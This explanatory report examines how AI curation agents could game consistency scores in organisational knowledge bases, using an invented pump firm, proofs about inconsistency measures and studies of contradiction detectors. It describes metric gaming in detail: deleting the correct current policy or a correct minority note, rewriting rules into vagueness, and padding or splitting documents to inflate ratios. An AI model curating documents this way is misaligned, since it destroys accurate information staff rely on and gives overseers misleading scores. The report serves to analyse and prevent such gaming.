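# How document-curation agents can raise consistency scores by deleting, merging or rewriting documents

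## The agent, its metrics and its powers over documents

An organisation's knowledge base is the collection of documents it relies on for answers, such as policies, manuals, notes and runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operating a system or machine). Staff add documents and seldom remove old ones, so duplicates and instructions from different years accumulate. A curation agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that can edit, merge, label or delete these documents. Companies already offer such agents. Stonly, a software company, advertises agents that check customer-service articles for duplicates, stale content and contradictions, and Anthropic's *Dreams* produces a tidied copy of an AI agent's own memory.

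Contradictions are the easiest thing to count when checking whether document curation has worked. A consistency score is any number that improves as detected contradictions fall. It is a proxy measure, a quantity that people reward because they can count it, in place of the accurate and usable knowledge they want. An agent can raise the score by reconciling documents, but also by deleting a correct claim that few documents support, merging documents about different things, or rewriting a rule until it has no definite meaning. Metric gaming means improving a proxy measure in ways that do not advance, or that harm, the goal it stands for. The harm here is information loss, which occurs when an edit removes content that readers could previously learn from the knowledge base.

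### How a curation agent works

Many contradictions in company records result from how organisations write. Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026), in *Mem++*, point out that organisations usually record a change to an earlier decision in a new document, so a policy set in March, revised in June and reversed in September produces three documents. Rules also differ by place. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes a single invoice decision that draws on a procurement policy, a standard procedure and instructions specific to one subsidiary.

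The agent begins by looking for documents that might contradict or repeat each other. The number of pairs to check grows quickly with the size of the collection. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives it as 435 for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. Agents therefore reduce the number of candidates first. Mem++, the memory system that Yehia and colleagues built for organisational records, does this in an optional tidying pass. The pass uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It groups documents whose embeddings are close enough to that of the group's first member, and a language model then judges only documents in the same group.

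The model then gives each group one of three labels. "Conflict" means that one fact took a new value over time. The document with the latest date stays current, and the pass marks the older ones as superseded but leaves their text in place. "Restatement" means that the documents say the same thing in different words. The model writes one merged text of at most 220 tokens (roughly 160 English words), and the system withdraws the originals from search. "Distinct" means that the documents only look alike, and they stay as they were. The outcome depends on these labels, and the search step makes them harder to get right because it selects similar texts, which are the easiest to confuse.

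Other systems give agents different powers over documents. The merge in *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory scheme for AI agents, replaces the originals with a generated text if that text passes two checks and stays within a length limit. The scheme can also retire an outdated fact reversibly. *STACKFEED* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) lets agents edit, add and delete sections of a document. *DeepRefine* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets its agent insert links, delete links and replace items in a knowledge base of linked facts. Whether any of these edits is destructive, meaning that nobody can recover the earlier text, depends on what the surrounding system keeps.

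Whether an agent needs permission to act matters as much as which actions it can take. *From Scattered to Structured* (2026), a proposal for managing knowledge about software architecture, has the agent resolve minor inconsistencies alone but ask the responsible people before it removes outdated information or merges conflicting decisions. This is a sensible safeguard, but the agent would still judge which inconsistencies are minor, and a small rewording that removes a rule's substance could arguably pass as a minor fix.

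### Eight documents of an invented firm

Suppose a firm that sells and services pumps, with eight documents in its knowledge base.

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Current global refund policy: 30 days |
| B | Global refund policy of 2023, since replaced: 14 days |
| C | Refund policy for country X, in force: 14 days |
| D | Runbook: restart the pump at 80 °C |
| E | Field engineer's note: restart the pump at 60 °C |
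| F | Maintenance guide for one pump model |
| G | Near-identical guide for another model, with different torque values (how hard to tighten the bolts) |
| H | Holiday calendar |

The engineer who wrote E is right, and an inquiry would prove it, but nobody has held one. E is therefore a minority position, meaning a claim that appears in few documents or is held by few authors, whether or not it is correct.

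The firm's detector ignores scope, meaning the place, period, product or group to which a statement applies. It compares what two texts state and flags four pairs: A–B, A–C, D–E and F–G. It flags no pair that includes the holiday calendar.

### Three metrics and the edits that move them

The contradiction count is the number of flagged pairs, here four. The duplicate count is the number of pairs whose text similarity exceeds a chosen threshold; assume that only F–G qualifies. The consistency ratio accounts for the size of the collection. One common-sense version is the share of document pairs that carry no flag, 1 − K/P, where K is the contradiction count and P = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among n documents. Eight documents make 28 pairs, so the firm starts at 24/28, or 0.857.

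| Edit | Contradictions | Duplicates | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Delete A | 2 | 1 | 0.905 |
| Rewrite A as "refunds follow the applicable period" | 2 | 1 | 0.929 |
| Delete E | 3 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Merge F and G | 3 | 0 | 0.857 |
| Add an unrelated document | 4 | 1 | 0.889 |
| State in A, B and C where and when each applies | 4 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Delete A, E and G | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

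Deleting A clears two flags, more than any other single deletion. But A is the only document that gives the refund period now in force for most customers. After the deletion, the remaining refund policies agree on 14 days. The vague rewrite improves the ratio more than deletion does, because it clears the same two flags without removing a document. A careful archivist would state the scope of each policy, but this does not improve the score when the detector ignores scope.

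The agent can bring all three metrics to their best possible values with three deletions but no fewer, and every set of three that does this includes A. With the version in the last row, the firm also loses the correct restart temperature and the torque values for one of its pumps.

The choice of denominator also affects whether a deletion improves the score. Deleting E lowers the contradiction count but doesn't change the ratio, because the number of pairs falls by the same proportion. If the firm divided flags by documents instead, the same deletion would count as an improvement, from 4/8 to 3/7. A knowledge base with one document left has no pairs, so the ratio is undefined and somebody has to decide what to report.

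That decision can itself create an incentive, as a calculation in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) shows. The paper covers models that extract facts from a document and are trained with a reward that includes a consistency ratio, the share of triggered logical rules that the extracted facts satisfy. If a document has ten correct facts that trigger no rule and the designers score its consistency as zero, a model gains by adding two false facts that trigger a rule and satisfy it. Its accuracy term falls, but its total reward rises from 0.800 to 0.936. If the designers score the case as 1.0 instead, the model gets an unearned 0.2 for extracting less. An organisation makes the same mistake when it reports 100% consistency for a nearly empty knowledge base. The paper proposes dropping the consistency term when no rule applies and reweighting the other terms, so that the honest output scores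 1.000 and the padded one 0.936.

Pair-based metrics also miss contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are considered together. Any two of "the audit starts on Monday", "the audit ends on Tuesday" and "the audit takes three days" can be true together, but not all three. He et al. prove that such cases exist at any scale, so finding no contradictions between pairs does not establish that the documents are consistent.

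### Real conflicts and their look-alikes

Two statements are in real conflict if they concern the same thing, in the same period and scope, and cannot both be true. Most of what the invented firm's detector flags does not meet this definition. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory systems for personal assistants, distinguishes three situations that a detector can easily confuse. In temporal supersession, a newer state replaces an earlier one. In a correction, somebody identifies a stored statement as wrong. In contextual coexistence, statements that seem to contradict each other remain valid in different contexts. The survey treats all three as types of conflict and warns against resolving them with a single rule that always favors the newest entry.

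The pair A–B is a supersession. B no longer applies, but it is still a true record of what applied in 2023, and a customer's dispute about an old purchase may depend on it. A–C and F–G are cases of coexistence, because the global and country policies are both in force and each torque value is right for its own pump. D–E is the only real conflict, because the same pump cannot have two correct restart temperatures under the same conditions. It would become a correction once an inquiry showed the firm which document to change.

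"Newest wins" gives a tolerable answer only for A–B, and only if the old text is kept. For A–C, it keeps the policy with the later date and discards a rule that is still in force. For D–E, it settles an engineering question by date, so reissuing the runbook with a new date would be enough to select 80 °C. The tidying pass in Mem++ has no label for an open disagreement, so if its model labelled D–E a conflict, the document with the later date would count as current, though the other would stay in the store.

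The survey's scheme also needs some adjustment to fit an organisation. A person who tells an assistant "I have moved to Leeds" has authority over that fact, but a company has many authors, and a later statement may come from someone with no power to change the earlier one. Yehia and colleagues give the example of Mem0, a memory system that overwrites stored information when new information conflicts with it, so a proposal can replace an approved decision and leave no trace of it. To recognise a correction in a firm, an agent must therefore know who may correct whom, which it often cannot tell from the text of two documents.

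### Four causes of harm

If the agent deletes E, the engineer's note, the firm's loss is the same whatever the cause. But the deletion could have four explanations, which require different remedies.

One is training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many actions, and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. If the reward is a consistency score, the model learns to make deletions that clear flags. Huang and colleagues trained models to edit knowledge bases in only 30 to 40 training steps. Their reward, though, was how much more accurately a separate model answered questions from the edited knowledge base than from the original. A less careful developer could use the same method with a reward based on a contradiction count.

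An agent can make the same deletion without any such training if it is instructed to bring contradictions below some number. It may have no proper way to settle D–E, because it can delete a note but cannot hold an inquiry or heat a pump. It can then meet the target only by the wrong means, and an agent that takes the instruction literally will use them.

Managers can end up selecting an agent that deletes more, even if it has no trained habit of deleting and no explicit target. Suppose a firm tries ten configurations of an agent, with different prompts and similarity thresholds, and keeps the one that leaves the fewest flags. If the configurations that delete more leave fewer flags, the firm will keep one of them, although no model was given the score. The system of Gupta and colleagues automates a search of this kind. It generates alternative versions of a knowledge base, scores each one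 and builds on the best, without changing the underlying model. They scored versions by the accuracy of answers and measured coherence separately, by asking a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well each change fitted the theme of the original document. On a collection of news articles, the edits raised accuracy on unseen questions from 26.3% to 37.3% but received a coherence rating of 1. They suggest that this is because true updates disrupt a text. For example, an article about one king's coronation becomes less coherent when the next king's coronation is added. Thematic fit differs from freedom from contradiction, but a manager choosing by that rating would have had grounds to reject a useful set of edits.

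The remaining explanation is plain error. The agent mistakes E for an outdated note and deletes it, and would have done so even if nobody were scoring it. He and colleagues measured something close to this. They gave language models sets of about 30 claims with a few contradictions among them and asked for the largest consistent subset. The models had no reward at stake and were told to preserve as much as possible. On claims built from small edits to Wikipedia articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57%. On a second dataset, with simpler conflicts, Opus 4.6 kept 98%. Newer models have since appeared and may do better. Repetition can make such errors worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found this in agents that repeatedly condensed their own past experience and combined cases that did not belong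 together.

Only training, instruction and selection count as metric gaming. None of them requires an intention to deceive, only that the score shaped what the agent did or which agent the firm kept. The distinction between gaming and plain error matters in practice because a more capable model should make fewer plain errors, but under a bad metric it may find the deletions that raise the score faster.

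### What a direct test would need

An experimenter could tell gaming from error by running the same agent on the same documents with and without a reward for consistency, then comparing how well people or models answer questions the agent never saw. No published study appears to have done this for a knowledge base. The closest is the work of He and colleagues, but their models were not rewarded for consistency. Huang and colleagues did train with a reward, but it was for answer accuracy. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* shows by calculation that a model can benefit from gaming a consistency term, but the model it considers extracts facts and has no power over documents.

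The case has to rest on evidence from related areas. Proofs about inconsistency measures hold for any agent, whatever led it to act, but they assume an ideal detector. Measurements of real detectors show how often a flag is wrong, but not what an agent would do in response. Controlled experiments on merging, and on agents that tamper with the checks they have to pass, show the behaviour in other settings. Organisational records and incident reports come from real workplaces, but they usually lack a comparison group, and many of the curators in them are human.

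## What logic proves about inconsistency scores

Three deletions gave the invented pump firm a perfect score, and the same can happen in other document collections. Logicians and database researchers have proved which edits can improve or worsen scores of this kind, and their proofs hold regardless of who makes the edits or why. They use inconsistency scores, where zero is perfect and lower is better.

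### Two requirements and their consequences

Parisi and Grant (2019), in *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases*, define an inconsistency measure as a function that gives every collection of statements a number from zero upwards, or infinity. Write I(S) for the score of a collection S. The function must satisfy two conditions, which logicians call postulates:

- Consistency: I(S) = 0 if and only if all the statements in S can be true together.
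- Monotony: if T contains every statement in S, then I(S) ≤ I(T).

Under monotony, adding a statement never lowers the inconsistency score, because it cannot remove a contradiction that is already there. If an agent deletes document d, what remains is part of S, so I(S without d) ≤ I(S). Deletion therefore never worsens the score, even if the document is correct and the firm has no other copy. An empty collection counts as consistent because it contains nothing that could be false, so an agent that deletes everything gets a score of zero, the best possible, under every measure that fits the definition.

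The score does not depend on whether the documents are true, because the function takes only the collection as its input. If the engineer were wrong about restarting the pump at 60 °C, the firm would still hold the same eight texts, and the score of each edited version would be unchanged. No measure computed from the texts alone can give a better score for keeping the engineer's note just because the note is right.

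The result about deletion may not hold when a rule requires a record to exist. Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues (2021), in *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases*, decline to adopt this form of Monotony for that reason. If every order must refer to a customer on file, deleting a customer who has orders creates a violation. An organisation could write similar rules for its documents, such as "there must be a current global refund policy", so that deleting document A would worsen the score. An agent could still satisfy this rule by keeping A but removing everything definite from it.

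### Penalty and Dominance

Two further postulates describe how a measure responds to particular edits. Both concern minimal conflicts, which are sets of statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one statement were removed. Parisi and Grant call a statement problematic if it belongs to at least one minimal conflict, and free if it belongs to none.

Penalty requires the inconsistency score to fall whenever somebody deletes a problematic statement, whereas Monotony requires only that the score not rise. Penalty applies equally to both sides of a conflict, so deleting either the runbook that gives 80 °C or the note that gives 60 °C lowers the score.

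Dominance concerns rewriting a statement p as a vaguer statement q. If p does not contradict itself and implies q, dominance requires I(S with p) ≥ I(S with q). Under this rule, replacing "customers have 30 days to claim a refund" with "customers have a limited time to claim a refund" can never worsen the score.

Doder and Vesic (2015), in *How to Decrease and Resolve Inconsistency of a Knowledge Base?*, extend this to rewriting a whole collection. They prove that such rewriting never raises a score exactly when the measure satisfies a slightly stronger form of Dominance, which also covers statements that contradict themselves. In the extreme case, an agent replaces every document with a sentence such as "refunds are available or they are not". The Consistency postulate alone then guarantees a score of zero. The collection still has eight documents, so a check on the number of documents would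 not detect the change.

Doder and Vesic report that Mu and colleagues object to Dominance as a requirement. For example, one pair of notices says "the valve is open" and "the valve is closed". Another says "the valve is open and the pump is off" and "the valve is closed". The second pair arguably has the milder problem, because nobody disputes that the pump is off, but Dominance rules out scoring it as milder.

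Parisi and Grant check ten measures against these postulates. When statements can take any logical form, no measure satisfies both Penalty and Dominance. Four satisfy Penalty, another four satisfy Dominance, and two satisfy neither.

### The eight documents scored

Five of the ten measures are easy to compute for the pump firm. The drastic measure is 1 if there is any conflict and 0 otherwise. The conflict count is the number of minimal conflicts. The size-weighted count gives each minimal conflict a weight of one divided by its number of members, on the view that a contradiction is less serious when it takes more statements to produce it. The fourth measure is the number of documents in at least one minimal conflict. The fifth is the smallest number of deletions that would make the collection consistent.

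The firm's detector flags the pairs A–B, A–C, D–E and F–G. If its results are correct, these four pairs are the only minimal conflicts, and only the holiday calendar is free.

| Measure | Start | Delete A | Delete B | Delete E | Penalty | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Conflict count | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Size-weighted count | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
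| Documents involved | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Deletions needed | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | No | No |

Deleting A, the correct current policy, gives the best result in every row, though sometimes another deletion does equally well. To restore consistency by deletion, an agent must remove at least one member of every minimal conflict. No other single deletion resolves both the A–B and A–C conflicts, so every smallest repair, which takes three deletions, includes A.

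Measures that assign blame give the same result. In *On the Measure of Conflicts*, Hunter and Konieczny (2010) first define a statement's blame as the amount the score falls when it is removed. Applied to the conflict count, this gives A a blame of 2 and the other six problematic documents 1 each. They then propose a better-founded method based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. For the conflict count, it splits each conflict equally among its members, so A gets 1 and the others get 0.5 each. Livshits and colleagues suggest that a cleaning system could use such values to decide which records to address first. That makes sense if a person then reads the documents, since A is at the centre of the refund confusion. But an agent that deletes in order of blame would start with A, the policy that most customers need.

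### How much protection a failed postulate gives

If a measure fails Penalty, some deletions don't improve it. In the example, this protects the wrong documents. Deleting B, the replaced 2023 policy, leaves the number of deletions needed at three, because A still conflicts with C, while deleting A lowers it to two. The drastic measure doesn't change until the last conflict is gone, so an agent gets no credit for partial progress, but the agent can still bring the measure to zero by deleting A, E and G. The Consistency postulate requires every other measure to reach zero at that point too.

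The conflict count fails Dominance because a vaguer text can be part of more conflicts. For example, suppose there are four documents about an audit. The first states that the audit starts on Monday and takes three days, and the second states that it ends on Tuesday. The other two are notices that it starts on Monday, one of which also gives a time. The only minimal conflict is between the first two documents. If an agent shortens the first to "the audit takes three days", it no longer contradicts the second by itself, but it does when combined with either notice. The number of minimal conflicts therefore rises from one to two.

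A detector that compares only pairs would miss both new conflicts, so its count would fall from one to zero. If such a detector makes no mistakes, rewriting a document to say less can remove flags but never add one. The original text implies the vaguer text, so any document that contradicts the vaguer text must also have contradicted the original. The theoretical measure catches some evasive rewriting that the pump firm's simpler count misses.

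The number of deletions needed also fails Dominance, but only because logicians treat a collection as a set, in which two identical statements count once. If every document counts separately, replacing a text with a vaguer one cannot raise this number either. If a smallest set of deletions that makes the original collection consistent includes the original text, deleting the vaguer text instead works equally well. If it does not include the original text, the remaining documents are consistent and stay consistent when the vaguer text replaces the original.

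### Padding a ratio

Parisi and Grant distinguish absolute measures from relative ones, which divide the amount of inconsistency by the size of the collection. Their definition covers only absolute measures, because Monotony does not suit a ratio that falls when someone adds consistent material.

This lets an agent improve the score without resolving any conflicts. The pump firm has four conflicts in eight documents, a ratio of 50%. If the agent adds 32 documents that introduce no conflicts, the ratio falls to 4/40, or 10%. The four conflicts remain, and readers have more documents to search.

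The share of document pairs without a flag is even easier to inflate, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of documents. The firm starts with a share of 0.857. With 29 documents there are 406 pairs, and four flags leave the share just above 0.99. The agent can reach 29 documents without writing anything new by splitting the holiday calendar into 22 short pages and keeping the other seven documents.

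An absolute count prevents this trick because free documents don't affect it, but deletion can still improve the count. Reporting the count and the ratio together doesn't help much either, because deleting A improves both.

### Merging as deletion or weakening

Monotony and Dominance also cover merging. If an agent merges two conflicting claims by keeping one, it has in effect deleted the other, so by Monotony the score cannot rise. The agent can also write a disjunction, a text that allows for both claims, such as "restart the pump at 80 °C or 60 °C". Each original claim implies the disjunction, so this merge is equivalent to replacing both documents with the weaker text and then deleting one copy. Under any measure that satisfies Dominance, neither step can raise the score.

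The disjunction is true if either document is right, but it is of little use to a technician. A merged maintenance guide has the same defect if it gives two torque values without naming the pump models. Naming them would make the guide correct, since each value would again apply to the right model.

An agent can also copy both claims into one document without reconciling them. The contradiction remains, and its contribution to the size-weighted count rises from 0.5 to 1 because a single document now contradicts itself. A detector that only compares documents with each other would no longer detect the conflict.

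### Weighing consistency against information

Researchers in this field have long known that a collection can become consistent by losing content. Grant and Hunter addressed the problem in two papers, *Measuring the Good and the Bad in Inconsistent Information* and *Measuring Consistency Gain and Information Loss in Stepwise Inconsistency Resolution* (2011). They propose to judge each step of a repair, whether deletion, weakening or splitting, by how much consistency it gains and how much information it loses. Splitting breaks a compound statement into its parts, so that a later step can remove only the part that causes the inconsistency.

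Splitting is the most careful of the three, but it can raise the conflict count. Suppose the runbook and the engineer's note disagreed about how long to wait before restarting as well as the temperature. The two documents would form one conflict. If an agent split each into a statement about temperature and a statement about waiting time, there would be two. An agent told to lower the count at every step would avoid splitting, even though splitting makes a precise correction possible.

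Both good and bad edits can weaken a text. "Customers have 30 days", read as a rule for all places and times, implies "customers outside country X have 30 days under the current policy". The archivist who adds that scope therefore weakens the text, as does an agent that replaces the number with "the applicable period". Unlike a conflict count alone, a measure of information can distinguish the two edits, because the scoped policy still gives each customer a definite answer.

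How far the remedy goes depends on how information is measured. Doder and Vesic use a definition from earlier work by Hunter and Konieczny. Under this definition, adding a statement to a consistent collection leaves its information unchanged if the statement already follows from the collection, increases it if the statement is compatible but does not follow, and reduces it if the statement negates something the collection implies. A collection has the most information when it leaves only one possible state of affairs.

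If 60 °C and 80 °C are the only candidates for the restart temperature, "80 °C or 60 °C" contains less information than "80 °C", so this measure correctly counts the vague merge as a loss. But it gives "80 °C" alone and "60 °C" alone the same value, though one is wrong, because each specifies a single temperature. Since each claim negates the other, the two together get a lower value than either one alone. Deleting the engineer's note therefore counts as a gain in information as well as in consistency. In practice the deletion loses information, because the firm's staff can no longer learn from the collection that an engineer disagreed with the runbook.

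A different measure might score the case differently. Grant and Hunter prove that any two of the inconsistency measures they examine are incompatible, and so are any two of the information measures. An organisation that wants to balance consistency against information therefore has to choose which measures to use, and that choice can change which edit ranks best.

Doder and Vesic also note that Grant and Hunter do not specify how to weaken a given statement, and propose their own method. Each statement rules out some possible states of affairs, and a collection is inconsistent when its statements together rule out all of them. The smallest weakening makes one statement stop ruling out one state. To repair the collection, an agent picks a state and weakens every statement that rules it out. Doder and Vesic prove that the result has the maximum information whichever state the agent picks. They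 define distances between collections and show that picking the state ruled out by the fewest statements always gives a nearest consistent collection.

For the firm's refund period, this amounts to a majority vote. Only document A rules out 14 days, while B and C both rule out 30. The agent would weaken A, and the collection would then give 14 days for everyone. The method minimizes information loss by its own definition but still removes the correct policy.

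### What a good progress measure rewards

Livshits and colleagues want a score that can show progress in data cleaning, and they ask for four properties. The score should be above zero whenever the data break a rule (positivity), and stricter rules should never lower it (monotonicity, which here concerns the rules, not the data). No single operation should change the score vastly more than operations can on other data (bounded continuity). As long as the data break a rule, some available operation should lower the score (progression).

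Most of the measures they examine lack at least one of these properties. The smallest total cost of a repair has all four, but for many sets of rules no efficient way to compute it is known or expected. For repairs by deletion, they therefore propose an approximation that allows fractional deletions. It keeps all four properties and can be computed in reasonable time. For the pump firm, it also comes to 3.

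Progression is a reasonable requirement for a score that tracks progress. But if deletion is the only operation available, it also guarantees that an agent can always improve the score of inconsistent data by deleting something. Careful correction has no such guarantee under the usual counts. Livshits and colleagues give an example of two records that together break two rules. Correcting one value leaves the records in conflict, so the number of conflicts stays the same, whereas deleting either record reduces it to zero. In another of their examples, no single change of a value lowers the number of violations, although a sequence of changes would remove them all. An agent that looks only one step ahead would conclude that only deletion works.

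In experiments by Livshits and colleagues, the minimum-repair score responded well to ordinary errors. When they added random errors to eight datasets, the score rose almost in proportion. They also ran HoloClean, an automatic cleaning system, on hospital data with 15 rules, adding one rule at a time, and the score fell almost in a straight line. They had chosen the hospital data because earlier work had shown HoloClean to be very accurate on it. The test therefore shows that correcting real errors lowers the score, but leaves open whether other changes to the data would lower it too. The researchers describe such measures as only one of several indications of progress.

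Their small example with five airport records shows that a repair can bring the score to zero and still keep false values. They altered four values in three of the records, and the smallest repair then takes three deletions. One possible repair keeps the record with two false values and deletes the only unaltered record for the same town, while another does the reverse. Both bring the score to zero.

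### Repair costs and who sets them

Livshits and colleagues also let each operation have a number, called its cost, which can reflect how much people trust a record or how much a change would affect. Changing a person's postcode, for example, might have a lower number than changing their country, and deleting the record might have a higher number than either. If the database doesn't contain these numbers, every deletion is assigned 1.

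For the pump firm, that default again leads to deleting A, because removing A has a weight of 1 and removing both B and C has a total weight of 2. The repair with the lowest total weight keeps A only if A weighs more than B and C together. Every further document that gives 14 days raises the weight that A needs, so the correct policy becomes harder to protect as old copies accumulate.

Suppose the firm gives A a weight of 5 and every other document a weight of 1. The repair with the lowest total weight now deletes B, C and one document from each of the other two conflicts, for a total of 4. Deleting A still lowers the score from 4 to 2, while deleting B lowers it only to 3, because the score counts only the repairs that remain. The weights therefore protect A only if the firm also penalizes the agent for each edit by the weight of the document. Deleting A would then lower the score by 2 but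 incur a penalty of 5, while deleting B would lower it by 1 and incur a penalty of 1.

Even then the repair with the lowest penalty deletes C, which is in force in country X. No set of deletion penalties can save all three refund policies, because any repair by deletion must remove A or C. The firm would need to allow an operation with a lower penalty, such as adding the scope to each policy, and use a detector that takes scope into account. Livshits and colleagues leave the trade-off between consistency and information loss in databases to future work.

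Somebody outside the scoring system also has to set the penalties for different edits. The firm can settle some of them in advance without knowing who is right in any dispute. For example, it can penalize deleting a document more than adding a note, and deleting a policy in force more than deleting one it has replaced. The people responsible for the policies are best placed to set these penalties. If the agent could edit them, or if a manager whose results depend on the score could set them, the penalties would be as easy to game as the score.

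For the restart temperature, nobody can set the right costs before an inquiry. Equal costs would leave the choice to chance, and costs based on the number of supporting documents would count against the engineer. An agent could instead ask questions. In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Inconsistency Handling*, Salhi models restoring consistency as a dialogue in which one party asks questions to isolate a single consistent part of the collection and the other gives answers meant to obstruct this. The model provides a way to measure the effort a repair takes. An organisation could use a similar measure to budget for inquiries, though the answers would help only if they came from someone who had checked the pump.

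### From proofs to real agents

The results about deletion hold even when the detector is inaccurate. If a detector checks each pair of documents separately and always returns the same result for the same pair, deleting a document removes the flags attached to it and creates no new ones. Some of those flags may be false, so an agent can improve its score by deleting a document that never contradicted anything. The results about vague rewriting depend more on the detector's accuracy, because a real detector might flag a vague sentence by mistake.

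A perfect detector that accounted for scope would flag only the conflict between D and E. Document A would then be safe, and the conflict count would start at 1. Deleting either the runbook or the engineer's note would still bring the count to zero.

The proofs cannot establish whether real agents raise their scores in these ways. To do so, an agent must find an edit that improves the score and have permission to make it. It may also have an honest alternative that scores equally well. For example, deleting the engineer's note clears one flag, but so does correcting the runbook after an inquiry. Both edits result in the same conflict count, so we can only learn which one an agent makes by observing it.

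## How accurately contradictions are detected

Contradiction detectors make many mistakes, and an agent scored on detected contradictions gets the same credit for resolving a false detection as a correct one. The detector's error rates therefore affect how much sound text the agent may delete, merge or rewrite.

### From documents to flags

A detector retrieves statements related to the one it is checking and judges whether they contradict it. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, an agent built at Stanford University to do this for the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE works on atomic facts, which are short statements that a reader can check individually.

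For each fact, CLAIRE searches Wikipedia and uses the results to choose its next search. In the study's tests, it had ten steps and received 15 passages per search. It can also request a note distinguishing people or things with similar names, or an explanation of an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis. A language model then scores the fact from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a passage clearly contradicts it. CLAIRE flags facts that score above a chosen threshold.

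A fact-checker has to keep searching after it finds a passage that supports a claim. One Wikipedia table dated the title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, possibly because the first duke was born that year, but articles elsewhere gave 1515. A fact-checker that stopped at the table would have confirmed the wrong date.

### The Wikipedia study

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. It flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions. From this, the researchers estimated that 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

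Contradictions are so rare that labelling a random sample with enough of them to compare detectors would be expensive. The researchers therefore built WikiCollide, a benchmark with a higher proportion of contradictions. They extracted 89,300 facts from articles that Wikipedia's editors treat as especially important, then used a simple detector to discard those that showed no sign of a contradiction, which left 1,880. Annotators removed facts that misrepresented their source and labelled the remaining 955, of which 34.7% contradicted something else in Wikipedia. More than half of these contradictions were numerical, and many of the numbers differed by only one unit, often a year.

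CLAIRE, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, achieved the highest AUROC on the test half of the benchmark, 75.1%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen contradicted fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one. CLAIRE therefore ranked about one in four such pairs wrongly, while guessing would get half of them wrong.

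AUROC covers every threshold, but a detector in use needs a single one. At the threshold used in the test, CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3% and its F1 was 69.6%. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real contradictions that are flagged. These figures imply that CLAIRE caught about 86% of the contradicted facts and wrongly flagged about 42% of the consistent ones.

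All the systems in the study often confused different people or things with the same name. For example, one fact in the benchmark concerns a Jonathan Browning born in 1859, while Wikipedia has an article on his father, a gunmaker of the same name born in 1805. CLAIRE also wrongly flagged rounded numbers, translated titles, facts about different periods and differences of scholarly opinion as contradictions. An editor who tried it complained that it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive.

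The researchers concluded from early tests that language models could not reliably verify contradictions on their own, so they left the decisions to human editors. CLAIRE shows an editor the suspect claim, the conflicting passages and an explanation. In a trial with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, participants found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools, although one was annoyed by how often it was wrong. These editors lost some time to false flags, but an agent that acts on flags without review might delete or rewrite a correct statement.

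### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a knowledge base contains 10,000 facts, 330 of which (3.3%) contradict another fact, and a detector catches 70% of these but wrongly flags 30% of the rest. No study measured these two rates on such a collection, but they are roughly what an AUROC in the mid-70s allows. The detector then flags 0.7 × 330 = 231 contradicted facts and 0.3 × 9,670 = 2,901 consistent ones, so only about 7% of its flags are right.

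Consistent facts outnumber contradicted ones by 29 to 1, so the result depends mainly on how often the detector raises a false alarm.

| Contradicted facts caught | Consistent facts wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) | 231 | 2,901 | 7% |
| 86% (CLAIRE on WikiCollide) | 42% (CLAIRE on WikiCollide) | 284 | 4,061 | 7% |
| 70% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 231 | 967 | 19% |
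| 70% (assumed) | 3% (assumed) | 231 | 290 | 44% |

The last row is probably the closest estimate for random Wikipedia facts. In the sample of 700, 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags were wrong, so about half were right and the false-alarm rate was about 3%. CLAIRE did much worse on WikiCollide because the benchmark's consistent facts had been selected for looking contradictory. Benchmark accuracy may therefore not transfer to random facts, and 7% is too pessimistic for Wikipedia as a whole. A company archive full of revised policies and near-identical manuals might be more like the benchmark than like a random sample, but this would need measuring.

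### Tests on company documents

Companies rarely release their internal documents, so some researchers generate artificial ones. For *ContraGen*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) created 84 documents for an invented aerospace company and planted contradictions in them. For example, one document says the company has finished introducing its wing design software, while another says the introduction has been delayed until March.

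They tested a small classifier that labels pairs of sentences, GPT-4o as a judge, and a combination of the two. Within a single document, the combination reached a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 83.3%. Contradictions between documents, which matter more for a knowledge base, were harder to detect:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% | 89.2% |
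| Combination | 57.8% | 73.8% |

These results imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 31% of the harmless pairs and the combination about 10%. The test set consisted of pairs that at least one detector had flagged, plus the planted contradictions, so the harmless pairs were harder than average. But about 15% of the pairs were real contradictions, probably a far higher share than among randomly chosen pairs. Human reviewers who rated the quality of these documents noticed only 54% of the contradictions.

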